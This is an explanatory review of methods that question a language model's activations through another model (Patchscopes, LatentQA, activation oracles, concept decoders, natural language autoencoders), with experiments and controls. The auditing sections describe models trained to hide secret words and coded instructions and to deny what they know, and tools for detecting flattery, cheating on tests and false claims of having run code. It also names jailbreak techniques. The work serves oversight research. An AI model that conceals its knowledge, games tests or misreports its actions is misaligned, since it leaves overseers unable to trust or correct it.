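An observer model is usually a language model with extensive knowledge of its own, so when it correctly answers a question about a target's activations, the answer may come from that knowledge rather than from the activations.

### Putting activations into another model's prompt

Two methods from 2024 let researchers question activations in ordinary language. The method of Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, needs no training and has four steps:

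1. The target processes a text that mentions the United States, and the researchers record its activation for the word "States" at one layer.
2. If the observer is a different model, a conversion adapts the recorded numbers to its format. If it is a copy of the target, they can stay as they are.
3. The observer processes a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The largest city in x", up to a chosen layer.
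4. The researchers replace the observer's activation for "x" with the recorded one, and the observer carries on and writes its answer.

The observer never receives the original text. If its answer contains "New York City", the researchers count the largest city as extracted from the activation.

Patchscopes was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six of 12 kinds of facts and less accurate on one. At naming a company's chief executive, its accuracy was 47.8% and the probe's was 5.0%. But the test included only facts that the target, GPT-J, could complete correctly, and GPT-J was also the observer. The observer could therefore already produce the names and only had to identify the company from the activation, while the probe had to learn the names from a small training set.

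Ghandeharioun and colleagues also applied the method to the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", one layer at a time. From the earliest layers, the observer described a country in the United Kingdom, then a royal title, and at layer six Diana herself, "famous for her beauty and humanitarian work". The sequence suggests how the target assembles a name from its parts. The remark about Diana's beauty is weaker evidence of what the activation contained, since an observer that has recognised the name can add it from its own knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the observer can add information as it processes the inserted activation, so an answer does not prove that the activation contained all of it.

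Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained the observer for the job. A language model does not normally receive a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits their training with addressing this mismatch. A commercial language model writes prompts that give the target some attribute, such as a goal or a persona, along with questions and answers about it. One question asks how the assistant will express itself, and the correct answer is that it will be creative and visual, with metaphors from art and design. The observer receives the question and the target's activations for every word of the input at one layer. With φ for the observer's weights, the objective is:

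choose φ to minimise the average of: −log p(written answer | question, target's activations)

Pan and colleagues call this Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). The written answers describe the prompt that the target received, but nobody measured what the target did with it. Copies of a target, by contrast, were trained on measurements of how the target's behavior changed when activations were swapped or hints were removed.

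### A right answer about Alice

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested both methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* The first author, Millicent Li, is not the Li who trained models to explain their own computations.

In the opening example, the target receives a text that names Alice but doesn't mention a country, and the observer has to say which country she comes from. A faithful observer reads the country from the target's activations, which reflect what the target knows about Alice. An unfaithful observer reads only her name from the activations and then answers from its own knowledge or assumptions about her.

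Suppose the target has learned that Alice is from Norway, while the observer learned from its training data that she is from England. The faithful answer would then be "Norway", even if Alice really is English. If both models had learned that she is English, the two kinds of observer would give the same answer and no score could distinguish them. Most tests of these methods have this problem, because researchers usually build the observer from a copy of the target. Matching the two models made explainers more accurate in earlier experiments, but it also makes it harder to tell whose knowledge the observer is reporting.

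### Taking the activations away

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, each as both target and observer. The questions covered six kinds of facts from earlier evaluations of the methods, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

For the text-only control, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, without any activations. If the questions required information from inside the target, this model should have done worse than the observers.

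The input-reconstruction control used another network, trained on 8.8 million short passages to rebuild the target's input from its activations. An ordinary model then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. With the activations for every word, the reconstruction was almost perfect. The phrase "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" was recovered except for a capital letter. From a single activation, one network produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", keeping the structure and the date but not the place.

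The table gives the results for Llama. The last column uses text rebuilt from all the activations at one layer, and its average is calculated from the six scores above it.

| Question about | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Food's country of origin | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
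| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's maker | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On Ministral, the text-only control had the highest average score, 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LIT and 0.27 for Patchscopes. Rebuilt text again scored as well as the original, at 0.68.

LIT beat the text-only control on both questions about athletes, by statistically significant margins. Millicent Li and colleagues point out that ordinary chat models tend to give long answers, which may not reach the point within 20 tokens, while LIT has learned to answer briefly. They also write that rebuilt text always does better when the observers are limited to a single layer, but in their own results LIT at layer 15 scored 0.68 on positions and 0.83 on sports, against 0.58 and 0.76 for the rebuilt text.

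The researchers give Patchscopes many attempts at each question by inserting the activation at every layer of the observer in turn and accepting a correct answer from any of them. With only one layer on each side, its average falls to about 0.1, compared with about 0.3 for text rebuilt from a single activation. Its scores are also unstable. The average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same test sequentially instead of spreading it over several processors.

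These controls do not show that the observers ignored the activations. An observer answering "The official currency of x" can get the country only from the activations. But it would score the same if it took only the country's name from them and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. A high score on these questions is therefore evidence that the activations preserve the input, which the user of the target can usually read anyway.

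### Invented people

To find out whose knowledge the observers report, the researchers gave target and observer different facts. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person. They then fine-tuned targets on these texts, which came in three versions:

- In the original version, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket.
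- In the shuffled version, the same attributes belong to different people, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, names and attributes are both made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The observers had not trained on any of these texts. The researchers ran each target on "My name is" followed by a person's name, and asked the observers about that person. The name was the only clue in the input, so any reliable knowledge of the shuffled or fantasy facts had to come from the target.

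With the original facts, LIT's Llama observer named the right country for 72% of the people, compared with 36% for the text-only control. Its Ministral observer was right every time, compared with 3% for its control. These results alone don't establish that LIT was reading the target's knowledge, though they could easily suggest it.

With the shuffled facts, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3% for Llama and 1% for Ministral. The researchers then scored Llama's answers about the shuffled target a second time, using the original facts, which this target had never been taught:

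| Attribute | LIT: facts the target was taught | LIT: original facts | Patchscopes: facts the target was taught | Patchscopes: original facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 3% | 94% | 9% | 14% |
| Food | 3% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Drink | 0% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Music genre | 6% | 49% | 10% | 39% |
| Sport | 8% | 36% | 24% | 41% |
| Board game | 1% | 42% | 27% | 47% |

For 94% of the people, LIT answered with the country their name suggests instead of the one its target had learned. Averaged over the six attributes, its answers matched the original facts 40% of the time and the target's facts 3.5%. Oddly, LIT gave the original countries more often when reading the shuffled target (94%) than the target that had learned them (72%), and the paper does not explain why.

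Patchscopes' higher scores on sports and board games, 24% and 27% for the facts its target was taught, may come from guessing, since there are few common sports and games and the method gets one attempt per layer. To test this, the researchers asked an ordinary Llama each question as many times as Patchscopes had attempts, without giving it any activations, and accepted any correct answer. It scored 19% on both attributes. They attribute the remaining gap to the ordinary model's longer answers.

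On the fantasy facts, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, even though the target had learned these facts reasonably well. When prompted directly, it completed 86% of the countries and 50% of the board games correctly, while an untrained Llama completed none.

### When the target knows nothing

An observer that was never trained on the word "Veloria" may fail only because it cannot name what it reads. The researchers therefore trained an observer on an enlarged fantasy world of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, before the LIT training. They held out some of the people, so the observer had seen the kinds of answers but not those individuals.

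Its accuracy on the people it had not met rose from zero to an average of 24% with LIT and 35% with Patchscopes. By itself this might look like successful reading. But then the researchers replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had never heard of the fantasy world:

| Attribute | LIT, target knows the facts | LIT, target does not | Patchscopes, target knows the facts | Patchscopes, target does not |
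|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20% | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Food | 25% | 45% | 35% | 38% |
| Drink | 33% | 28% | 33% | 34% |
| Music genre | 23% | 23% | 47% | 42% |
| Sport | 15% | 26% | 34% | 35% |
| Board game | 28% | 28% | 43% | 50% |

A faithful observer's score should have fallen sharply, because the target had not learned the facts. Instead, the average rose slightly, to 27% for LIT and 37% for Patchscopes. The two tests are not perfectly comparable, because the paper describes the second as using names that the observer had learned. The observer did not need the target's knowledge in either test, since some answers about those names could have come from its own training, and the answers about unfamiliar people could be lucky guesses from a short list.

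The zero on the fantasy facts is harder to interpret. The target could recall a person's country when completing a sentence about it, but the country may not have been present in its activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna". A linear probe trained on activations from the enlarged world was right in only about 25% of cases, compared with 10% for uniform guessing among ten answers. The activations may have contained little of the information, which could partly explain why the observers failed, or 160 people may have been too few to train a probe.

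This objection is weaker for the results with shuffled facts. If the target's activations contained nothing about Mohammad Aziz's country, a faithful observer would have had no grounds to answer "Pakistan". But the scoring gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and a user who sees only the answer can't tell that the observer supplied information missing from the activations.

Another experiment did find a trace of the target's own knowledge. The researchers gave the shuffled target a list of attributes followed by "Their name is", and asked a Patchscopes observer that had learned only the original facts to name the person. The observer never produced the full name, but at the target's last layers it got part of the name right in 14% of cases. With a target that had also learned the original facts, it scored zero. Li and colleagues explain that the target was already about to write the first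 name, so an observer from the same model family only had to finish that step. This information did come from the activations, but simpler tools that read off a model's next word could also provide it.

### What the score rewards

The observer in the rain example from *A Survey of Explainable AI* goes wrong because its training rewards users' approval. The experiments with invented people show that scoring an observer on whether its statements are true of the world is also enough to make it go wrong. For a question about Alice's country, the score depends on whether the observer recovers Alice's name and knows where she comes from, regardless of what the target believes about her.

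This route is also easier for the observer to learn. Names and topics are present in the activations for almost any text, and the observer can use its general knowledge with every target. To report what the target itself has added, the observer would have to learn how the target stores its facts, which would not lower the loss where the two models agree.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) finds a related fault in LatentQA's training questions. Many are about specific details of a complicated prompt, and the activations may not contain those details, so the questions could teach an observer to guess. They are also about the user's prompt, not the target's own reasoning.

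An observer can also take its answer from the wording of the question. In one example from Li and colleagues, the target had read about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin. When the question included the suggestion that the currency was the forint, "but I'm not sure", LIT corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. When the question included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, LIT answered that it "is indeed the Shekel". Even harmless rewording lowered LIT's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on average, and by far more on some questions.

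In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to keep an observer's own knowledge out of its answers by splitting its work in two. One network rebuilds a text from a single activation without seeing any question, and a separate model then answers from that text alone. This uses the input-reconstruction control as a method in its own right, and a person can read the intermediate text to see where an error arose. They tested it on questions about the main point and the details of short texts, where general knowledge should help less. With Llama as the target, their method scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for LIT and 0.03 for Patchscopes. However, the rebuilt texts were often repetitive. The method reduces invention, but because it aims only to recover the input, it does not reveal what the target concluded from what it read.

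### Controls for an observer

Li and colleagues tested models of about 8 billion weights, mostly on short factual questions. They say larger models might behave differently, and they do not conclude that observers are useless. The LIT observers had trained on a single dataset, whereas later ones, such as those in *Activation Oracles* (2025), train on more varied tasks. But the same doubts apply to any observer that can answer from general knowledge, so a claim that it reads the target's internals needs controls like these.

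The simplest control is to ask the same questions without the activations. The control needs as many attempts as the observer and enough room for its answers, or the observer may score higher only because its answers are shorter. An observer can pass this test and still report its own assumptions, as the Ministral observer did when it beat its control by 97 points on countries.

It helps to choose questions that cannot be answered from the text. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part, while the observer received activations only from the first. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. A strong reader might still guess how the reasoning continues, so such questions also need a text-only comparison.

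A more demanding control, suggested by Li and colleagues, is to collect inputs for which the observer and target give different answers, then check whether the observer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. The observer's answers should be scored against both models' own answers, as with the shuffled facts, because a low score on the target's facts alone doesn't show where the answers came from. Researchers should also test a target that lacks the relevant knowledge altogether, since unchanged accuracy would show that the observer wasn't getting its answers from the target.

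Finally, researchers can keep the text fixed and change only the target. An observer that works from the text will then give the same answer every time. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test with a later type of observer, which trains by reconstructing activations. Three versions of the same model had each learned to conceal a different word. When the observer read each version on identical text, it named that version's word at 12% to 25% of the positions. It had never trained on any of the three versions.

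## Activation oracles and predictive concept decoders

In December 2025, two groups tried to build better observers than those trained on LatentQA's questions, with nearly opposite methods. In *Activation Oracles*, Adam Karvonen and co-authors gave the observer full activations and trained it on many more kinds of task, so that it could answer almost any question about them. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, gave their observer only a short list of concepts computed from the activations, which a person can also inspect.

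### A million training examples

An activation oracle starts as a copy of its target. For Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, the training set has a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby text | 600,000 | the words just before or after the activations |
| Classification | 336,000 | yes or no, such as whether a film review is negative |
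| System prompts | 64,000 | questions about the target's instructions, such as its tone |

A system prompt is the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The 64,000 questions about these prompts come from LatentQA, and the classification questions come from seven existing datasets. Predicting nearby text needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any collection of text. Training on this task also makes the oracle good at recovering text the target has just processed, which complicated later tests.

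To ask about three activations, a researcher writes a prompt with the layer they came from, three question marks as placeholders, and the question. At an early layer, each target activation is then added to the oracle's own activation for the matching placeholder:

new activation = h + |h| × v ÷ |v|

Here h is the oracle's activation, v is the target's, and the bars stand for length. If h has a length of 10 and v a length of 200, the formula scales v down to a length of 10 before adding it to h. The oracle receives the direction of v but not its size, so it can take activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment. LatentQA's observers replaced h with v, but doing so at this layer made activations grow about 100,000-fold during training.

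Training took 10 processor-hours for Qwen and 90 for Llama. In a summary of the work, Anthropic notes that an oracle uses more computation to answer one question than was needed to produce the activation, while a linear probe uses almost none.

### Auditing models that keep secrets

The main tests were four audits, three of which used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the first, twenty versions of Gemma each give hints about one secret word without writing it. In the second, other versions of Gemma treat the user as a man or as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. In the third, a version of Llama follows extra instructions written in a code and does not disclose them. The auditors asked each model for its secret, recorded its activations and asked the oracle a single question.

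The oracle named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. It recovered 59% of the coded instructions, compared with 52%, and identified the user's gender correctly 97% of the time, also better than the earlier methods. Those methods used up to four steps tuned by hand for each task. The oracle needed one question, which the researchers chose from two they had written for each task by testing both on a separate set of prompts.

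The audits also included methods that only prompt the target, for example by having it complete a message that begins "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best of these on the secret words and on gender, but not on the coded instructions.

For the fourth audit, the researchers fine-tuned six models on harmful advice about money, extreme sports or medicine. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on a harmless request for a joke. An AI agent read ten of the oracle's descriptions, questioned both models and guessed the subject of the fine-tuning. It scored about 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject. An existing method that needed tuning for each task scored the same, and questioning the models alone did slightly worse. To score higher, the agent would have had to notice that the models were misaligned, and only one of the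 six clearly misbehaved outside its subject.

These results are better evidence that an observer reads activations than most of the scores for earlier observers. The secret words and the users' genders were not in the text, and the oracle had trained only on the original models, so it could not have learned the secrets from its training data.

Karvonen and co-authors also made their own version of the test that LatentQA observers had failed, which uses invented people with shuffled facts. In about 14% of cases, oracles for the open models gave the fact that the target had learned, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The Claude oracle reached 35%. It is unclear how much a perfect reader could have recovered, because the targets' own knowledge was fragile. They answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives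 50%.

### Whether variety helps

The researchers compared oracles trained on the system-prompt questions alone, on those plus classification, and on all three tasks. The oracles trained on all three did best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, and were within the margin of error of the best result in the other two.

Adding tasks also adds examples, so to separate the two effects they trained two Qwen oracles on 400,000 examples each. The first trained only on system-prompt questions and classification, while 60% of the second's examples involved predicting nearby text. The second did better on most tests despite having fewer question-and-answer examples. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still, so both variety and quantity helped.

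The benefit differed between models. On Gemma's secrets, an oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions was already close to the best earlier methods. However, its results depended heavily on the learning rate. It identified the user's gender 91% of the time at the best rate and 65% at the second best. Training on the full mix gave more stable results.

### The same oracles on ordinary reasoning

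In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) objected that models with implanted secrets can be unrealistic. They tried the released Qwen3 oracles mostly on ordinary models solving problems, and found the oracles of little use.

Many of the oracle's answers were too vague to be wrong. In 77 tests on problems in mathematics, physics and logic, an AI judge classed 49.4% of the answers as generic. A typical generic answer was that the model "is uncertain about its calculations", which applies to almost any such problem. Specific answers were often confabulations. While the target worked out how to arrange plates around a table, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned eggs laid by two hens.

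Even a right answer might only restate words that the target had just written. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion, and more than half of the oracle's training examples reward it directly. They therefore designed three tasks in which the nearby words could not help:

- The target was about to give the answer to an arithmetic problem. The true answers ranged from −8,369 to 2,408, but the oracle kept predicting 10 or 12.
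- The target had changed its verdict on a moral dilemma to suit the user, without mentioning the user in its reasoning. With activations from the whole response, the oracle's AUC for detecting this was 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on its own training data.
- The target had received either a complete puzzle or one with a necessary detail missing, and the oracle read activations for identical words in both cases. It gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified the missing detail.

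The researchers also asked the oracle why a target model was about to change course in its reasoning, as models often do with the word "Wait". Across 2,300 such points, about 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. That share fell to about 5% after the researchers removed answers that a language model could have given from the preceding text.

The researchers also tested the oracle by changing an earlier step in 15 pieces of reasoning, so that the target model had a different reason to change course. They kept the words whose activations the oracle read the same. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before those words. The answer stayed the same in five cases and became wrong in two.

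### Censored topics and a control without activations

Chinese models such as Qwen know about subjects like the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square but often refuse to discuss them or give false accounts. An oracle that could tell when a model is withholding something would be valuable to auditors. Jakkli and colleagues tested this on three censored topics, with three trials for each. Adding up their results gives:

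| Set-up | Trials in which it reported censorship |
|---|---|
| Oracle with the target's activations | 5 of 9 |
| Oracle without activations | 7 of 9 |
| Ordinary Qwen, reading the transcript | 5 of 9 |

Nine trials are too few to rank the three, but the oracle clearly did not need the activations. It is a copy of Qwen, so it already contained the censored facts, and its fine-tuning seems to have weakened its censorship.

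The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends, as standard checks, using tasks that cannot be solved from nearby text and running the same oracle without activations. The second check differs slightly from the text-only controls for earlier observers, which used an ordinary model. The oracle keeps its fine-tuning, so the comparison also shows changes that the fine-tuning caused, such as the weaker censorship here.

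The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. They scored 0.45 out of 1 at predicting the target's previous words, compared with 0.20 for a language model given the same words without activations. When choosing among four possible reasons for a change of course, the oracle was right 66% of the time and a language model 47%, but there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

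The clearest success came when the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to the target's activations. The target's reply still looked normal, and a language model that read it detected nothing unusual, but the oracle's answer mentioned "the mysteries of the sea". Jakkli and colleagues suggest that implanting a secret may shift a model's activations similarly, which would make such models unusually easy to audit. This can only partly explain the good audit results, because the models with secret words and genders were trained on 90% ordinary conversation to reduce such traces.

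### Retraining the oracle

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix these faults. They replaced LatentQA's questions with questions about how the target model's reasoning would continue, and replaced most of the web text with the target's own reasoning. They also took activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the activations they inserted into the oracle.

To measure progress, they built AObench, a set of 11 tasks that includes secret words, invented people and several tests that the first oracles failed. One task puts the same words after different text and checks whether the oracle's answer changes. The scores below are adjusted so that guessing scores zero.

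| Change to the original training | AObench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Target's own reasoning instead of web text | 0.274 |
| New questions | 0.310 |
| All changes together | 0.435 |

The adjusted score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, but many answers were still vague. Bauer and colleagues also report that the score for avoiding confabulation rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, after an initial setback. They attribute the setback to the new questions, which led the oracle to make specific claims that a judge could mark as wrong. They describe a marginal gain in ability and a substantial gain in ease of use.

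Their results also weaken some of the criticism. On a test for answers that flatter the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. It almost always answered "no", but it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct. They argue that this bias largely explains the poor result in the earlier study, but that study already reported an AUC of 0.60, so the difference probably comes from the data, the target or the choice of activations.

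The choice of activations matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a target model was about to change course, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with a single activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With about 20 activations it matched an ordinary Qwen that read the full text, and with 50 it did better. Jakkli and colleagues had supplied only a few activations.

A footnote in the retraining paper reports a less encouraging early result. A model trained on the same tasks, but given the text instead of the activations, did about as well as the oracle. The team is too unsure of this run to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles could still be used to establish what a given activation contains, but as monitors they would offer nothing beyond a model trained to read the text.

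### Knowing when to trust an answer

An oracle gives an answer even when the activations don't support one, so an auditor needs a measure of confidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five such measures on four oracles, using 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each combination.

The oracle's stated confidence was useless. For one model hiding the word "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. When the researchers asked the same question 20 times, the right answer came up in 75% of the replies and the wrong one in 10%. Bauer and colleagues had also found agreement between replies useful. Their oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time overall, but 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten replies agreed. Only 19.4% of cases had that much agreement.

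The best results came from scoring all 20 candidate words directly, which more than doubled one oracle's accuracy. But an auditor looking for an unknown problem does not have a list that contains the right answer. Accuracy also depended on the layer. On a Qwen model with 27 billion weights, the oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with those from three quarters of the way through. Torrielli and colleagues could pick the better layer because they knew the secret words, which an auditor would not.

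Agreement also cannot show where an answer came from. An observer that always infers a person's country from their name would give the same wrong answer 20 times if the name were misleading.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compares an oracle with other ways of detecting misbehaviour, such as flattery, false claims of having run code, and cheating on programming tests. The scores are average AUCs over five tests on a Qwen model with 27 billion weights:

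| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Asking the target itself | 0.776 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Stronger model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Target trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Target with a trained observer role | 0.907 |

The method in the last row adds a separate role to the target's weights and trains it to answer questions about the target's behaviour, with extra training to keep that behaviour from drifting. Two larger models trained on the same questions scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing weights with the target helped. The comparison with the oracle does not isolate the value of reading activations, because the oracle had different training data. But an auditor with the whole transcript would have done better here by giving the transcript to a strong language model than by using the oracle.

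### A list of concepts between target and observer

Anthropic points out that an oracle can also make inferences that the target has not made. If the target's activations encode several facts about a user, the oracle might infer from them that the user is Irish and report this as the target's belief.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a narrow channel between the two models. An encoder turns the activation for each token into a list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions from the lists alone:

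concept strengths = W × activation + b

list = the 16 largest strengths, with all others set to zero

W and b are the encoder's weights. For the target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the encoder chooses from 32,768 concepts, each a direction in the target's activations. A second set of weights turns the chosen concepts back into numbers that the decoder, a copy of the target with an adapter, can process. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions.

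The training text comes from the web, in passages of 48 tokens. The target reads the first 32, the encoder turns the activations for tokens 17 to 32 into lists, and the decoder has to predict the last 16 tokens from those lists. The researchers train the encoder and decoder jointly:

choose encoder and decoder to minimise the average of: −log p(next token | concept lists, the continuation so far)

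At this stage, the correct answer is the web page's actual text rather than what the target would have written. Huang and colleagues also tried training on the target's own predictions, which gave slightly worse results. After this stage, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as the user's job. This dataset included only conversations in which the target acted consistently on the assumption.

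The concepts have no names during training. Afterwards, an automated system writes a description of each concept based on the texts that activate it most strongly. By contrast, most concept layers inside a target model use concepts that are named before training.

### More training data, up to a point

Without a correction, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing in any list during a 72-million-token run. Adding a loss that pushes unused concepts towards current activations kept over 90% of the concepts in use.

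With this correction, the concepts became easier to describe as training data increased, but the gains levelled off at around 100 million tokens. Below 36 million tokens, the concepts were easier to describe than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same data. With more data, the concepts of autoencoders that used 50 features at a time were easier to describe. Huang and colleagues suspect that predicting text is too easy to keep improving the concepts.

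The decoder's answers also generally improved. Its training data did not include questions about users' age and gender. On these questions, it did worse than a LatentQA observer early in training but matched it from 36 million tokens on, even though the LatentQA observer received the full activations. Concepts from a ready-made sparse autoencoder worked poorly in the same role, so the joint training mattered.

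### Jailbreaks, secret hints and implanted concepts

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into doing something it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues applied three known jailbreaks to 50 harmful requests, gave the decoder concept lists from the prompt but not from the reply, and asked it what the assistant was thinking about. When the jailbreak presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful act in 50% of cases, while LatentQA and all the ways of asking the target did so in fewer than 30%. Results varied widely between jailbreaks, but the decoder did best on average.

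In the second test, the target had to name a prime number, such as the 9,950th, and was given the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the target tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint more often, but with 16 concepts it did so to a useful degree only after 72 million tokens of training.

A decoder could pass both tests just by recovering the text of the prompt from the activations, which is called text inversion. The dream prompt names the harmful act, and the decoder's answers about the prime numbers repeat the phrase "top-secret shortcut" from the prompt. A language model that read the prompts could also pass. The target did badly when asked about its own conduct, but this doesn't show that the information was available only in its activations.

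The third test avoids this problem. The target received only the message "Hi.", and the researchers shifted its activations towards one of 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the target did, though it had never been trained on altered activations. Like the pirate test for oracles, this tests whether the decoder can identify what is in the activations, and does not involve explaining a decision.

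### What a narrow channel can prevent

The list limits what the decoder can learn about the target, but the decoder can still guess from its general knowledge. With less information, it may have to guess more often. Unlike an oracle's user, the decoder's user can check an answer against the list. If the decoder says which country a person comes from and no related concept is active, the user has reason to doubt the answer.

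Huang and colleagues tested the decoder on 50 harmful requests that Llama refused. Llama usually gave the user's safety as its reason, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal or formal contexts.

That agreement is weaker than it looks because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless prompts. The question was also leading, since it asked whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself.

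In a second, more convincing case, Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which would be right if these were dates. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90%. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error. This is effectively a counterfactual test, so it supports the explanation more strongly than agreement between the decoder and the list does.

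A short list of concepts can also carry more information than a reader would get from it. There are about 10⁵⁹ ways to choose 16 concepts out of 32,768, and each chosen concept also has a strength. Because the encoder and decoder train jointly, they could in principle develop a code, as feature selectors and their predictors do. The encoder has less scope for this because it does not receive the question and, as a single layer, cannot compute a complicated answer. But in one example about a male user, the relevant concepts were described as the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which was in the conversation. The decoder had apparently learned to use these concepts as evidence that the user was a man, while a reader would have taken the descriptions literally.

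The channel also loses information. On a jailbreak that splits the harmful request between the characters of a storytelling game, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success, even though it had never trained that way. The decoder also did best on the secret hints without the limit. Allowing 32 concepts instead of 16 helped on the jailbreaks, but allowing 64 sometimes made the results worse, probably because such long lists were too unlike the training data.

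Some of the lost information may be about how concepts relate. A list with "doctor", "patient" and "deception" does not specify who deceived whom, and Huang and colleagues suggest encoders that could express such links. Training with the limit helped even after they removed it. A decoder trained on short lists and then given full activations recognised jailbreaks substantially better than the LatentQA observer, which had the same architecture and training data but was never limited to a short list.

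## Natural language autoencoders: observers trained to reconstruct activations

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, pass a few paragraphs of English from one network to another, whereas predictive concept decoders pass a short list of concepts. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a code. In an NLA, the input is one of the target's activations and the code is the English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and released others for open models.

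The main training needs no questions or labels, because the reconstruction is compared with the original activation. The finished NLA doesn't need a specific question either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this an advantage over observers that answer questions, since asking whether the target model represents a user as a Russian speaker already suggests a plausible answer.

### From activation to text and back

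An NLA consists of two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the target. The target itself stays frozen. Each training example has four steps:

1. The target processes a text, and the researchers record its activation for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five short passages describing it.
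3. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the recorded one, reads the description and computes a list of numbers as long as the activation.
4. Training adjusts both models to bring this list closer to the original.

With h for the original activation, scaled to length 1, and r for the rebuilt one, the objective is:

choose verbalizer and reconstructor to minimise the average of: |h − r|²

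The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to predict activations from descriptions. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words, which gradients can't pass through. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely.

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

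FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

Suppose the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they are equally common. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) for the first and (0.3, 0.7) for the second, the squared error is 0.18 each time, and the FVE is 1 − 0.18 ÷ 0.5 = 0.64. Always returning the mean would give an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1.

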